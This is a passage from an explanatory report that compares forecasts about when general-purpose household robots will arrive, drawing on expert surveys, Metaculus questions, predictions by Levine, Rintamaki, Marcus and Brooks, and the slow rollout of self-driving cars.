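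Lego requires much more precision, because the bricks have to line up before they will snap together. According to the same review, robots had barely begun to assemble flat-pack furniture. GPT-6 Astra later failed every attempt to insert a plug. Neither task involves Lego, but a robot that struggles with both is unlikely to be able to build whatever Lego set it is given.

Of the three forecasts, only the one about locomotion came true. Three tasks are too few to prove a pattern, but the result fits the evidence that balance and gait are easier for machines than skilled handling.

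Researchers have since moved many of their dates later. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), small groups of respondents gave average chances of 58% for laundry and 56% for Lego being feasible within ten years. In 2023, researchers still thought both more likely than not within ten years, and they put wiring a new house 17 years away, in 2040. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks compared were later in 2023 than in 2016, according to the journal version of the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

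They made the opposite mistake about software, expecting progress to come later than it did. In 2016 they expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and Asterisk counts that as achieved in 2021. More recently, a panel recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake. Its median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on the problems from one calendar quarter soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

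Survey respondents gave dates without reasons, so it is hard to say what the dates are based on. But in 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what would have slowed AI most over the previous decade, and respondents chose a smaller fall in the cost of computing. Researchers who think this way may expect robots to improve as fast as chips do.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. The 2047 date may therefore be of little use for predicting when robots will arrive.

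### Forecasts of general AI

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has two questions that help separate forecasts about software from forecasts about robots. The easier one is when a single "weakly general" system will pass several on-screen tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The stricter one has harder tests of that kind and also requires the system to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given written instructions and suitable hardware.

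In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stricter one. The middle half of the forecasts for the stricter question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The model car accounts for only part of the gap of about three years between the medians, because the other tests are harder too. Still, the gap suggests that these forecasters don't expect robots to lag software by decades.

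These dates move a lot. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of 2026 for the weaker question in early 2025. By this June the median had slipped to June 2028, before moving forward again. AI improved rapidly throughout, so some of the delay may reflect doubts about when anyone will run these particular tests. A late-2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows January 2032 for the stricter question, and that date has since moved forward. Forecasters can weigh compute, data and hardware however they like, and the medians don't show how they did so.

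The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) said 2047. That definition excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so neither date is a forecast for general-purpose robots. No large panel seems to have asked a comparable question about physical work in 2026.

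### What people in robotics expect

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself was 2030. His forecast rests mainly on the data that deployed robots would collect. Once robots are useful enough to deploy, he expects this experience to make them better, which will lead to more deployment. A reader commenting on *The One Nine Thesis*, an essay by another forecaster, Rintamaki, summarises Levine as believing that nothing can really replace data from robots themselves.

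Progress since then supports Levine's date more than his reason for it. Figure's robot finished more than half of its chores in unfamiliar homes within a year of the interview, but much of this year's improvement in robots came from recordings of people. Levine's company also sells robot models, so he has an interest in predicting an early date.

Jacob Rintamaki, a technology writer, made a much bolder forecast at the start of 2026. He wrote that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. He reasoned that developers could draw on simulation, internet video, recordings of people and teleoperation at the same time, and could let models compute for longer before acting. The robot company 1X had recently used 900 hours of first-person video, and Rintamaki thought developers could increase some sources of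 this kind more than a hundredfold within the year.

Rintamaki was right about the data. Dyna Robotics has since trained on a million hours of human video, over a thousand times as much as 1X used. But with less than four weeks left, robots are well short of his target. Figure's humanoid succeeded in 56% of its attempts in unfamiliar homes, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41% of its attempts with real two-armed robots, and neither works at human speed. His two goals also turned out to conflict, because letting a large model calculate for longer made robots more reliable but far slower.

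The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the opposite forecast for the same year, writing in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product". His forecast has held up better than Rintamaki's so far, but it is also much easier to satisfy because it is about adoption, and a robot can improve a great deal in a year without becoming a product.

Brooks has kept the longest public record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. Most of those about robots give the earliest year in which he thought something could happen:

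- **2028:** a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and another that carries parcels from a van into a house
- **2030:** dexterous robot hands on general sale, and an expensive robot that can get around almost any American home
- **2035:** an affordable version of that home robot

In July 2026 Brooks marked both 2028 predictions as correct 18 months early, because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He has been right about how slow robotics would be, and he says he was a little too optimistic overall. But a forecast that something won't happen before 2028 also comes true if it never happens, so his record is better evidence against early dates than for any particular later one. He has given 2040 as the latest date for the hands, adding "I hope!"

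Brooks may have been too pessimistic about homes. In July he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could cope with a real home's steps, clutter and narrow gaps, and that companies were filming on what amounted to movie sets. Two months later Figure tested its humanoid at tidying living rooms in 30 rented homes. That is easier than being able to get around any house in the country, but harder than the tests Brooks had described.

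In his newest forecast, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He makes the first prediction because he thinks developers are recording the wrong data. It will be hard to score, since he gives no number for "pathetic" and allows that dexterity may improve markedly.

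The safety prediction is based on hardware limits. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Manufacturers can make a humanoid lighter so that it does less harm when it falls, but a light robot isn't strong enough to hold up an elderly person. Better AI alone would not remove this tradeoff between weight and strength.

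Brooks is most sceptical about adoption. He mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, several times the yearly output that Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach by then. Many of the robots produced would also go to factories, so the forecast would probably fail even if the robots were ready today.

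### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long adoption can take after an impressive demonstration. Moravec noted in 2000 that research vehicles had driven themselves across whole countries in the 1990s, mostly without help. Waymo's engineers were testing on public roads in 2009. In 2025, about 30 years after the first long drives, Waymo ran taxis in five major American cities.

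Driverless taxi companies have had setbacks as they expanded. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in a major American city. It suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and General Motors closed it a year later. Brooks expects Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, as it planned, but in May it stopped using freeways after several safety incidents. He thinks Waymo won't reach 50 cities before 2028, because it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to do so.

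If Figure's test in 30 homes corresponds to Waymo's first road tests, the same 16 years would put a limited household service in 2042. If it corresponds to the cross-country drives of the 1990s, the date would be in the 2050s. The comparison could easily be too pessimistic. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, while a car that makes a mistake at speed may kill somebody, so household robots could start work with a much higher error rate. Developers also have far better learning methods than they had in 2009. But driving is easier in other ways, because roads have lane markings and traffic rules, a car doesn't need hands, and carmakers already knew how to build a durable one.

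The cars also still depend on people. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger has left open.

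Brooks therefore argues that companies have delivered less than the driverless cars they promised. Passengers may not care, as long as the car takes them home. Household robots could reach customers in the same way, with a remote operator taking over the hard parts, as 1X plans for NEO. If such robots count as general-purpose, they should arrive years earlier than if they must work alone.
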